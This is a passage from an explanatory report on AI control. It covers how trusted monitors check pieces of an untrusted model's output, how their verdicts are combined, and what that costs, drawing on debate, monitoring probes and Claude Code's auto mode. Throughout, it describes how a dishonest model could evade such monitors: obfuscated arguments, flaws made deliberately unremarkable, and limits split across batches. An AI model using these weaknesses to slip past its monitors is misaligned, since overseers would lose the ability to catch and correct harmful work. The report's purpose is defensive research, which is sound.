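Style probably made little difference to the readers of whole summaries. People wrote the true summaries and a model wrote the shuffled ones, so the readers could have been detecting style instead of order. But the scores hardly changed when the researchers had the model rephrase the true summaries.

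The last row of the table is Zheng and colleagues' repair, DoveScore. It splits a summary into events and descriptions and checks each against the source. It then sorts the supported events twice, once in the order that the source gives and once in the order that the summary gives, and compares the two. The final score is

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D,

where α is the share of all the facts that are events, E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the same share for descriptions, and O is 1 minus the shuffle degree. Take a summary with eight events and two descriptions, all true. If 14 of the 28 pairs of events are in the wrong order, O is 0.5 and the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Counting supported facts alone would give this summary a perfect 1.

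DoveScore beats checking single facts by almost 15 points, but it beats a simple reading of the whole summary by only one point and does slightly worse at the hardest level. It can only be as good as its sorting, which requires a model to see all the events together, so the repair gives up some of the advantage of small pieces. It also addresses only errors of order. If a summary left out the violence altogether, the remaining events could all be true and correctly sorted, and DoveScore would not penalize the omission.

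### Code that is safe or unsafe depending on the rest

Many faults in programs arise from how two pieces work together. One function in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, divides an array of data into a given number of equal parts. It doesn't check whether that number is zero, and dividing by zero crashes the program. Whether the missing check is a security flaw depends on the code that calls the function.

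| | The function checks for zero | The function doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| The caller checks for zero | Safe | Safe |
| The caller doesn't check | Safe | Can crash |

Each version of the caller occurs in some safe program, and so does each version of the function, so a monitor that sees only one piece has no good reason to reject it. The requirement has the same form as the rule that A and B never both occur, where A is a caller that doesn't check and B is a function that doesn't check. If the monitor flagged every missing check, it would raise a false alarm on two of the three safe programs.

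Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, investigated how often a vulnerability can't be identified from a single function. They took 100 functions labelled as vulnerable from each of three popular collections of mostly C code. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours studying the functions, the repairs that developers had later made and, where available, the public reports of the flaws. They found that only 151 of the 300 functions were the source of a real vulnerability. They judged that none of these 151 vulnerabilities could have been identified from the function alone, and their independent judgements on this question agreed 98% of the time.

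Most of the missing information was in the code of functions that the vulnerable function called (73 cases) or in the values that its callers passed to it (64). The rest depended on things like global settings, type definitions or files on the user's computer.

Conversely, the researchers took 90 functions labelled as secure and tried to think of a reasonable program in which each would cause a vulnerability. They succeeded for 82, so reading such a function alone can't establish that it is safe. Because these programs were invented, the functions may still be safe where they are actually used.

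This seems to conflict with the many papers that report high scores for finding flaws in single functions. Risse and colleagues found 81 papers on the subject in leading venues from 2020 to 2024, and 88% of them set the task up this way. To see what the scores might measure, they trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function. On one of three datasets, it reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published system. It scored 0.62 against 0.68 on the second, but only 0.11 against 0.48 on the third. A checker can apparently score well on some of these tests by learning which words tend to appear in vulnerable code. That would help little against an untrusted model, whose flaws may not come with the same words.

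*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reported a lower figure. Of 138 vulnerable functions sampled, 99 (72%) required evidence from outside the function. In 60% of these cases the evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one called, and in 19% it was in checks made by a caller. One example, a function from the communications library PJSIP, reads the next character of a text. It looks harmless, but a caller can already have moved the reading position past the end of the stored text.

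With samples of this size, chance can't explain the difference between 72% and 100%, but the methods also differ considerably. In the later study, the model Claude Opus 4.8 made the judgements, seeing only the function and a summary of the confirmed flaw. A flaw is easier to recognise after someone has described it, so the model may have counted some functions as sufficient that wouldn't be sufficient for a reader without the summary. Risse's researchers could look at the rest of the program, and they seem to have applied a stricter standard, under which a function was insufficient if code outside it could have made it safe. The data may also matter, because PrimeVul, the main dataset in the later study, keeps only flaws that developers repaired by changing a single function. This could favour flaws that are visible within one function.

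Reading single functions can still be useful despite both figures. Risse and colleagues asked for a definite verdict, but a monitor can also give a conditional one, as the CREED system does, and somebody can then check it against the rest of the program.

Most of these flaws can't be found without outside context, but a model given that context may still miss them. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the team behind the July study, added the text of callers, called functions and global variables to the input of two small code models from 2020 and 2022. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. The inputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, and newer models may cope better with the extra text. In the July study, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to request specific callers and called functions. Given a vulnerable function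 and its repaired version separately, it judged both correctly in 37.8% of cases, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 25% expected from guessing.

### An error that nobody can locate

An error in a long argument may lie within a single step and still be impossible for anyone to find. This problem came up in research on debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to supervise capable AI systems. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In later versions, a debater can break a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They continue with that claim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to settle, so the judge never has to examine the whole argument.

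This works only if an honest opponent can tell which of the smaller claims is wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. The researchers solved several problems by improving the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution. They thought it might also be an important limitation for Iterated Amplification, the method from the first section in which a person splits a question among copies of a model.

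Someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and no publicly known method could find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits this into two claims: that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range, and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that one of these is false, but not which, and must choose one to dispute. The debaters then repeat this with the chosen half. It takes about a thousand such choices to reach a single number that the judge can test by division. One wrong choice leads to a part of the range with no factor in it, so the judge would find the dishonest debater's last claim to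 be true.

Checking every step would find the error, but there may be far too many steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form an AI system can follow, but too long for the system to write out in steps a person could judge. The overseer can then examine only a small part of the full argument, and needs somebody to say which part.

Confidence scores don't solve the problem either. Suppose exactly one step of a 100-step argument is false, and nobody has any idea which. A monitor with perfectly calibrated confidence gives each step a 99% chance of being right. It gives the same scores to a second 100-step argument, in which each step has an independent 1% chance of being false. The first argument has no chance of being entirely correct, while the second has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%. An aggregator that sees only the scores must treat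 the two alike, because it lacks a fact about the first argument's steps as a group, that one of them must be false.

Prover-estimator debate, a method from a 2025 paper that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents on its website, is a reply to this difficulty. According to the paper, a dishonest debater can, with little computation, force an honest opponent to solve a problem too hard for any practical computer. In the new method, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the error. The prover then has to pick one of these claims and argue that the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

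In the example with the 600-digit number, the estimator could assign some doubt to every part of the range, and together these doubts would count against the claim that the number is prime. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate was wrong. A prover that doesn't know where the factors are can't tell which estimates are too low and which are too high, so not knowing is now a disadvantage.

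The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The most important is stability, which means roughly that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct is unstable, because lowering each step's probability from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability from 100% to 37%. A conclusion that rests on a majority of 100 separate measurements is much more stable. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to win with a true claim. Dishonesty still brings no advantage, so the assumption matters more for the method's usefulness than for its safety.

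The proof also assumes that the judge answers the simplest questions correctly, and that training has brought both systems to a point where neither could gain by changing its strategy. It is uncertain how many of the arguments that matter in practice are stable, and some researchers doubt that the result does much to solve the problem for question-splitting methods in general. Another obstacle is specific to trusted monitors, which are usually much weaker than the untrusted model. In the proof, an honest system can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but a trusted monitor may not have enough to make good enough estimates.

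## How should the verdicts on the pieces be combined?

In prover-estimator debate, small doubts about many parts of a claim can add up to a large doubt about the whole. An aggregator that works with a trusted monitor must similarly turn many uncertain verdicts into one decision. The most obvious rule is to reject an output if the monitor flags any piece of it. Ought's "weakest-link" rule, which worked this way, rejected 14 of 24 true claims about films.

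### How false alarms add up

Suppose the monitor wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability f, and its errors on different pieces are independent. It passes all n pieces of a harmless output with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so

false alarm rate for whole outputs = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False alarm rate per piece | 10 pieces | 100 pieces | 1,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
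| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces would therefore reject 63% of harmless outputs with 100 pieces. To reject only 5% of those outputs, its false-flag rate must be about 0.05% per harmless piece, or one in 2,000.

These figures are close to the worst case. The rate for whole outputs can't exceed n × f, which is 5% for 100 pieces at 0.05%, no matter how the errors are related. It is lower if the errors cluster. For example, an unusual coding style might make the monitor flag many functions in a few programs and none in the rest.

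Lowering f makes the monitor miss more harm. Suppose the suspicion scores of harmless pieces follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an output contains one bad piece that scores 3 points higher on average. With f at 1%, the alarm threshold is 2.33 and the monitor flags the bad piece 75% of the time. With f at 0.05%, the threshold rises to 3.28 and the monitor flags it 39% of the time. For an output of 1,000 pieces, the threshold must be 3.88, and the monitor flags it only 19% of the time. The bad piece's average score is the same in all three cases, but the monitor misses it more often because checking more pieces requires a higher threshold.

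The aggregator could instead keep f at 1% and reject an output only if it has several flagged pieces. With 100 pieces, requiring at least four flags lowers the false alarm rate for whole outputs to 1.8%. But this rule would reject an output with a single bad piece only about 6% of the time, usually because three false alarms happened to occur alongside the correct flag.

### The highest score or the sum

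If the monitor gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the aggregator can act on the highest score or on the sum of all the scores. The sum has an advantage because random errors partly cancel when it adds them up. For a harmless output, the sum of n independent scores has a standard deviation of √n. If harm raises the scores of k pieces by d each, it raises the sum by kd. The distance between good and bad outputs, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

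separation = kd / √n.

The AUROC of the sum is Φ(separation / √2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two noisy sums, one from a bad output and one from a good one. The table shows this AUROC for outputs of 100 pieces, alongside the AUROC of the highest score, which must be computed numerically.

| Harm in an output of 100 pieces | Separation of the sum | AUROC of the sum | AUROC of the highest score |
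|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pieces score 0.3 higher | 3 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Ten pieces score 0.3 higher | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| One piece scores 3 higher | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The first row could describe a report that leans slightly towards one supplier in every paragraph. A shift of 0.3 is hard to detect in a single paragraph, where the AUROC is only 0.58, but the sum of the scores over all 100 paragraphs detects it almost perfectly. If only ten paragraphs have the same slant, neither the sum nor the highest score detects it well. The last row could describe a program with one dangerous function. The shift of 3 is large for that function but small compared with the sum's standard deviation of 10, so the highest score works better than the sum.

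*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares the highest score with the sum of squared scores, which suits shifts that may go up or down. If only one of p scores has shifted, the sum of squares can detect it only if the shift is at least on the order of p^(1/4), while the highest score needs a shift on the order of √(2 ln p). For a million scores, those are about 32 and 5. As p grows, the sum of squares is essentially the best possible method if at least about √p scores have shifted, and the highest score is the best if no more than about p^(1/4) have. With 10,000 pieces, those boundaries are 100 and 10, but they are only a rough guide because the results describe the limit of large p.

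Between those boundaries, another method called higher criticism does better than both. Donoho and Jin developed it in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004) from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. It tries many thresholds and asks at each one whether more scores lie above it than chance would explain. In a version for scores that harm can only raise, the result is the largest value, over all thresholds t, of

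(N(t) − n f(t)) / √(n f(t)(1 − f(t))),

where N(t) is the number of scores above t and f(t) is the chance that a harmless piece scores above t. Among 1,000 harmless pieces, about ten should score above 2.33, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 25 do, the excess is nearly five standard deviations, even if none of the 25 reaches the 3.88 that the highest score would need to raise an alarm.

Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, defend using the highest score. The case against it assumed that all the shifted scores shift by the same amount. If the amounts vary at least as widely as a normal distribution, some will be unusually large, and the highest score then detects weak, rare shifts as well as any other method. Accidental flaws probably do vary in how suspicious they look, but deliberate ones may not, since an author who wanted to avoid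 attention would try to make them all unremarkable.

An overseer usually doesn't know whether to expect one bad piece or a slant in every piece, but can use both the highest score and the sum by allowing each half of the false alarms. In the 100-piece example, each test may then reject 2.5% of harmless outputs instead of 5%. The highest score detects the single piece shifted by 3 about 32% of the time instead of 39%, and the sum detects the slant in all 100 pieces 85% of the time instead of 91%. That seems a small loss in exchange for covering both kinds of harm.

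### A test on very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The researchers wanted to detect users asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity at each token, and trained most of them only on short prompts and conversations. They then tested the probes on prompts filled out with whole code repositories, sometimes with a short harmful request among them. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

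| How the probe combines the scores of tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A short request barely changes an average over a million tokens. Taking the highest score caught every attack, but the researchers had chosen the alarm thresholds on short prompts. A long prompt has many more harmless tokens that could score high, as the false alarm formula predicts, so a threshold that suits a short prompt is probably too low for a long one. The method in the last row averages the scores over small groups of tokens, which reduces the noise, and then takes the highest average.

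The probes also differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the aggregator. Another probe that used the highest scores missed 1.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.9% of the harmless prompts. The harm in these long prompts was also concentrated in one place, which favours using the highest score. In conversations that became malicious over several turns, the probe from the last row missed 26% of the attacks.

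### Combining scores for the steps of an argument

Verifiers that judge reasoning often score each step by the probability that it is correct. Multiplying these scores is a natural way to combine them, because if the steps are independent, the product is the probability that the whole argument is correct. But every extra step lowers the product, even a good one. Twenty steps with scores of 0.98 have a product of 0.67, while five steps with scores of 0.93 have a product of 0.70, so the shorter argument ranks higher even though each of its steps has a lower score.

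The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product, removes this effect and gives the long argument the higher score, 0.98 to 0.93. However, it can hide a single bad step: if 99 steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.01, the geometric mean is still about 0.95. The minimum score, 0.01, exposes the bad step, but it makes the verdict depend on the monitor's single worst judgement, as does the rule that rejects an output after one flag.

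Pengfei Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, measured how often the combining rule changes the result when the scores stay the same. For each mathematics problem, a verifier chose the best of 32 solutions. Zheng then added a copy of one solution with a single step deleted and recorded whether the choice changed. The choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven verifiers and two sets of problems, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. With one verifier from the Qwen family, the difference was only one or two points, which could be chance.

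Without any deletions, the product and the geometric mean gave that Qwen verifier almost the same accuracy. On one set of 500 problems, the chosen solution had the right answer 447 times under either rule. On the other set, it had the right answer 372 times with the product and 369 times with the geometric mean. But the two rules chose different solutions for 121 problems in the first set and 216 in the second, so an overseer who has to approve the argument as well as the answer would often be approving a different argument depending on the rule.

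The rule must also suit what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores for whether a step is correct from forward-looking scores, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. The product or the minimum is reasonable for correctness scores. A forward-looking score already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying such scores would count the same mistake repeatedly. Using only the last score worked significantly better with several verifiers. Similarly, if operators ask a monitor after each of an agent's actions whether the work so far looks harmful, the latest answer already covers the earlier actions, and adding up the answers would count early suspicions many times.

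### When the monitor's errors are correlated

The formula for the sum assumed independent errors. One monitor's errors on the pieces of one output probably aren't independent, because the pieces share an author, a subject and a style. If a report uses legal language that the monitor tends to find suspicious, every paragraph will score too high, and adding the scores will add up the error as well. If the errors on any two pieces have a correlation of ρ, then

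separation = kd / √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

When the 100 paragraphs each score 0.3 higher, a correlation of only 0.1 between their scores lowers the separation from 3 to 0.91 and the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.74. More paragraphs would hardly help, since the AUROC can't rise above 0.75 at this correlation. In general, n scores with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is about nine here and can't exceed 1/ρ, or ten, however many scores are added.

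*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same formula to panels of language models that vote. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent, apart from some items being harder than others. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Two established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

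*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges were worth 3.5 independent ones in another test. Errors were more correlated between judges that differed only in their random training seed (0.36 to 0.39) than between different models on average (0.24).

Both papers are about several judges of the same item, while here one monitor judges many pieces. The differences between pieces should lower the correlation between the monitor's errors, but its blind spots are the same on every piece, which should raise it. Operators can measure the correlation by comparing the scores of pieces from the same output, across a large set of harmless outputs. They can also reduce it by subtracting an output's average score from the score of each piece. This removes errors that all the pieces share, so a single bad piece stands out better, but it also hides a slant that affects every piece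 equally.

Sometimes harm doesn't affect the scores. Then d is zero, and so is the separation, no matter how many pieces there are. This is the case for the forty purchase orders, so the aggregator needs a different kind of information for them.

### Aggregators that carry content

The monitor can send the aggregator facts about a piece along with its verdict. The aggregator then updates a record after each piece and bases its decision on that record. The kind of record depends on the rule for combining verdicts.

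| Record | What it can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | A limit on a sum | Orders may not exceed $10,000 together |
| On-off state | A setting that commands switch back and forth | Backups must be on at the end |
| Positions or times | The order of events | Approval must come before payment |
| List of facts | Contradictions and forbidden combinations | Kim may not approve Kim's own request |
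| Summaries | Patterns that nobody listed in advance | Many harmless clicks that together are fraud |

A running total solves the purchase-order case. The aggregator adds the amount of each order to the total. With orders of $400, the total reaches $10,000 after 25 orders, and the aggregator stops the batch at the 26th because it would bring the total to $10,400. Forty orders of $200 total only $8,000, so the aggregator approves them. The monitor still sees one order at a time, and ordinary software does the addition, so there is practically no aggregation loss.

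This works only if the amounts come from the data that the payment system will use, because the model's description of an order could give a different figure. The total must also cover the same period as the rule. If $10,000 is a monthly limit but the total resets with every batch, the model can submit two batches of $9,600 in one month and the aggregator will approve both.

A list of facts can similarly help find contradictions. Suppose a report gives a company's profit as $2 million on page 3 and $3 million on page 40. The monitor extracts each figure along with the company, the year and the page, and software sorts the entries by company and year. This puts the two figures next to each other, so the software can flag the difference without comparing every pair of facts. A list of 1,000 facts has almost 500,000 pairs. But if page 40 calls the company only "the supplier", the entries may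 not match. The monitor must first work out what such references mean and replace them with names, as fact-checkers do when they rewrite claims to stand alone.

The order of events is harder to extract from a story than from a payment system, where payments have dates. A novel or a witness statement may only imply which event came first, so a model has to work out the order from the text, as in DoveScore.

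All these records except summaries depend on somebody knowing the rule beforehand. If nobody thinks to record who requested and who approved each payment, the aggregator can't later detect that they were the same person.

### Summaries of summaries

The AI company Anthropic had this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site, or might be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks. One click looks the same in both cases. Anthropic's existing classifiers gave each interaction a score, which discarded the information that could tell the two apart. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe the system that Anthropic added:

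1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and the summary has a few hundred. It covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details like the languages used.
2. The system collects these summaries, usually for one user. Hundreds of them fit into a single prompt.
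3. A model summarises the collection in a report on how the person uses Claude. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites typical interactions as evidence.
4. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions. This determines which reports go to a person.
5. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer also reads the cited prompts and a random sample of others before deciding whether to act against the user.

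For the click farm, the first step might produce hundreds of summaries like "the user asked Claude to click an advertisement on a shopping site". No single summary shows fraud, but a model that reads them together can detect the repetition. It doesn't need a rule about click farms, because its instructions also include reporting clearly harmful use that the list of harms doesn't describe. Sumers and colleagues report that the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly mention.

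Anthropic safety staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 96% received "Mostly" or "Yes" for accuracy, and 98% did for completeness. Sumers and colleagues considered summaries with those ratings good enough for deciding whether an interaction was harmful, though "Mostly" allows minor faults.

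If 2% of summaries leave out something important, a user with 200 interactions will have about four such summaries. This hardly affects the detection of a click farm, because the other 196 still show the pattern. It matters more when a single interaction contains the harm. The omission rate may also differ from 2% in such cases, since omissions aren't random. An account number or a small change to a security setting can seem unimportant until somebody knows what it is for. A summary of the purchase orders might omit the amounts and mention only "several orders for office supplies, each within the limit". Keeping a running total alongside the summaries would fix that, but only because the limit is already known.

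The ratings cover only the first step. Sumers and colleagues write that the quality of the reports on whole users is "harder to measure" because the reports contain more abstract conclusions. They found the reports highly reliable in practice and compared the harm levels with the reviewers' judgements, but published no figures for either. Checking whether flagged reports are right doesn't show how many harmful users had reports that looked innocent. The system also monitored people for misuse. If an untrusted model produced the work instead, the trusted monitor would have to write the summaries, and it may be less capable than the model Anthropic used.

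Developers have since applied the idea of looking at a whole sequence to their own models' actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows a model's entire course of action and can pause the work and alert the user.

### Sending doubtful cases to a better reviewer

An aggregator can set two thresholds, accept outputs that score below the lower one, reject those that score above the higher one, and send the rest to a better reviewer. Kramár's team tried this with the probes for Gemini. When the system sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the probe's verdict on the rest, its error score was lower than the probe's or Flash's alone, although the uncertainty was wide.

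In oversight, the only model stronger than the monitor may be the untrusted one, which can't review its own work. The better reviewer may then be a person, or the same monitor with more context or more time to reason.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system of the second kind. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. Before it carries out an action that could do damage, another copy of Claude, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a quick yes-or-no verdict. If the verdict is to block, the same model considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it answers. In both checks, the model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to accept a bad action.

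| | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real dangerous actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The extra check can cancel a block but never add one, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. It cancelled about 95% of the false blocks and, on real dangerous actions, about 11% of the correct ones. With only 52 such actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. More reasoning about the same information doesn't always settle whether the user agreed, so the checker sometimes needs to ask.

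Even a 0.4% false-block rate is high for a long session. If the errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic therefore doesn't end the session after one block. The agent is told why the action was blocked and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and asks a person. This rule tolerates scattered false alarms, and the delay is safe because the checker has already blocked each dangerous action it recognises. An aggregator that waited for three flags before blocking anything would let the first two harmful actions through.

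Human reviewers are not a dependable last resort if they get too many cases. Suppose a company checks 1,000 outputs of 100 pieces each, and one output contains a bad piece. If the false alarm rate is 1% per piece, the reviewers get about 1,000 false alarms and at most one real one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 testers, hired through a research firm, had to approve or refuse an agent's commands during a coding task. Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

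Anthropic ran this study in support of its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But the decline within a session is what one would expect from people who approve one harmless request after another. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, compared with 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, a reviewer probably does better with a few larger decisions, each with the relevant context, than with a long series of small ones.

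If reviewers see only flagged cases, nobody learns what the monitor misses. A company can estimate this by also sending reviewers a random sample of outputs that passed. If a perfect reviewer examined 300 of them and found no harm, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed outputs were harmful. If the reviewer noticed only 13.6% of harmful outputs, as the testers did, the company could only be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% were harmful.

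## What does splitting cost in time, money and quality of work?

Output splitting happens after the untrusted model has finished, so it can't make the work worse. It does add extra reading, some delay, and time people spend on false alarms. Task splitting adds all of these too, but it also changes how the untrusted model works, so the result may be worse than if the model had done the whole task at once.

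### The cost of reading

Suppose someone cuts an output of L tokens into n pieces, and the monitor receives c tokens of shared context with each piece. The monitor then reads

total reading = L + nc.

With pieces of s tokens, n is L/s, and the total becomes L × (1 + c/s). The proportion of extra tokens therefore depends on how long the shared context is compared with a piece. The table uses an output of 100,000 tokens and a shared context of 1,000.

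| Length of a piece | Number of pieces | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 110,000 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200,000 |
| 500 | 200 | 300,000 |

Halving the pieces costs little while they are much longer than the shared context, but it becomes expensive once they are shorter than that context. Splitting also increases how much the monitor writes. At 200 tokens of reasoning per piece, it writes 10,000 tokens for 50 pieces and 40,000 for 200, and developers usually charge several times more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads.

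A trusted monitor is usually a small model, which keeps these costs down. If it costs a tenth as much per token as the untrusted model, reading 300,000 tokens with it costs the same as reading 30,000 with the untrusted model. Software can also process the shared context once and reuse the result, if that context is the same for every piece and comes first in each prompt. Context chosen to suit each piece, such as the code that calls a function, seems to help a checker more, but it can't be reused this way.

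### Delay and reviewers' time

Several copies of the monitor can check different pieces at the same time. If each check takes three seconds, 50 pieces take two and a half minutes one after another, but about three seconds all at once. The aggregator has to wait for the slowest check. If one check in a hundred takes 30 seconds, the chance of at least one such delay is 39% with 50 pieces and 87% with 200. Checks that depend on earlier answers, as when the monitor requests another function, can't run at the same time. Checking delays an agent at every action if each one needs approval, but delays a finished report only once.

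Reviewers' time can cost far more than the monitor's reading. The company in the last section checked 1,000 outputs of 100 pieces each and got about 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them takes 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. At $60 an hour, that costs $10,000. If each output has 100,000 tokens, the monitor reads 200 million tokens, which would cost $100 at 50 cents per million. These prices are invented, but review would still cost more at quite different prices. So it often makes sense to pay for a second automatic check of each flagged piece before asking a person. Halving the length of the pieces doubles the number of false alarms if the rate per piece stays the same.

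### Subquestions answered in isolation

An early study of task splitting measured what isolation does to the quality of answers. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared three methods:

- The model reasoned step by step in one prompt and then answered.
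- The model wrote subquestions and answered them, all in one prompt.
- The model wrote subquestions, separate calls answered each one without seeing the original question, and a last call used those answers to choose the final one.

For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model asks when each band formed.

The researchers measured accuracy and faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasoning determines the answer. In one faithfulness test, they planted a mistake in the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and recorded how often the final answer changed. If the answer seldom changes, the model is probably not relying on the reasoning it wrote. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. If a model follows the suggestion without mentioning it, its stated reasoning omits the real cause of its answer.

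| | Step by step | Subquestions in one prompt | Subquestions in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column shows that writing subquestions lowered accuracy very little, while isolating them lowered it by nearly four points. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning, so isolation removed about two thirds of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. This was partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated such a subquestion instead of rewording it and again got no answer.

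Isolation made the reasoning more faithful by both measures. The user's opinion can't influence a call that receives only "When was the band The Shins formed?" For an overseer who reads the reasoning to find out why a model gave its answer, the added faithfulness could justify losing four points of accuracy. But an answer that depends more on its steps is also more likely to be wrong when a step is wrong, and the planted mistakes changed three and a half times as many answers under isolation as under ordinary reasoning. These tests are also indirect, since nobody could observe the model's real reasoning, and they cover only one model, which is now old.

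Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general reason to expect splitting to lose some quality. Suppose several agents divide up some information and pass messages to each other. A single agent with all the information could write those messages itself and then do whatever their recipient would have done. The lowest achievable error with all the information therefore can't be higher than with the messages. This theorem assumes that the agent makes ideal use of its input. A real model may use a long or confusing input so badly that it would do better with the messages.

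They tested the idea on questions that require several facts, giving every system the same limit on reasoning tokens. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 42.6% over four models and two sets of questions. Dividing the question into ordered steps gave 38.7%, and dividing it into separate subtasks gave 39.9%. Three other designs, including one where agents debate the answer, let every agent see the whole question and scored between 42.0% and 42.3%. The loss seems to come more from dividing the question than from using several agents.

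The exception that the theory allows for also appeared. When the researchers replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, a chain of separate steps clearly beat the single agent. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30%, and also when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, so a somewhat distracting input was not enough to give splitting an advantage in this test.

### One agent against a team

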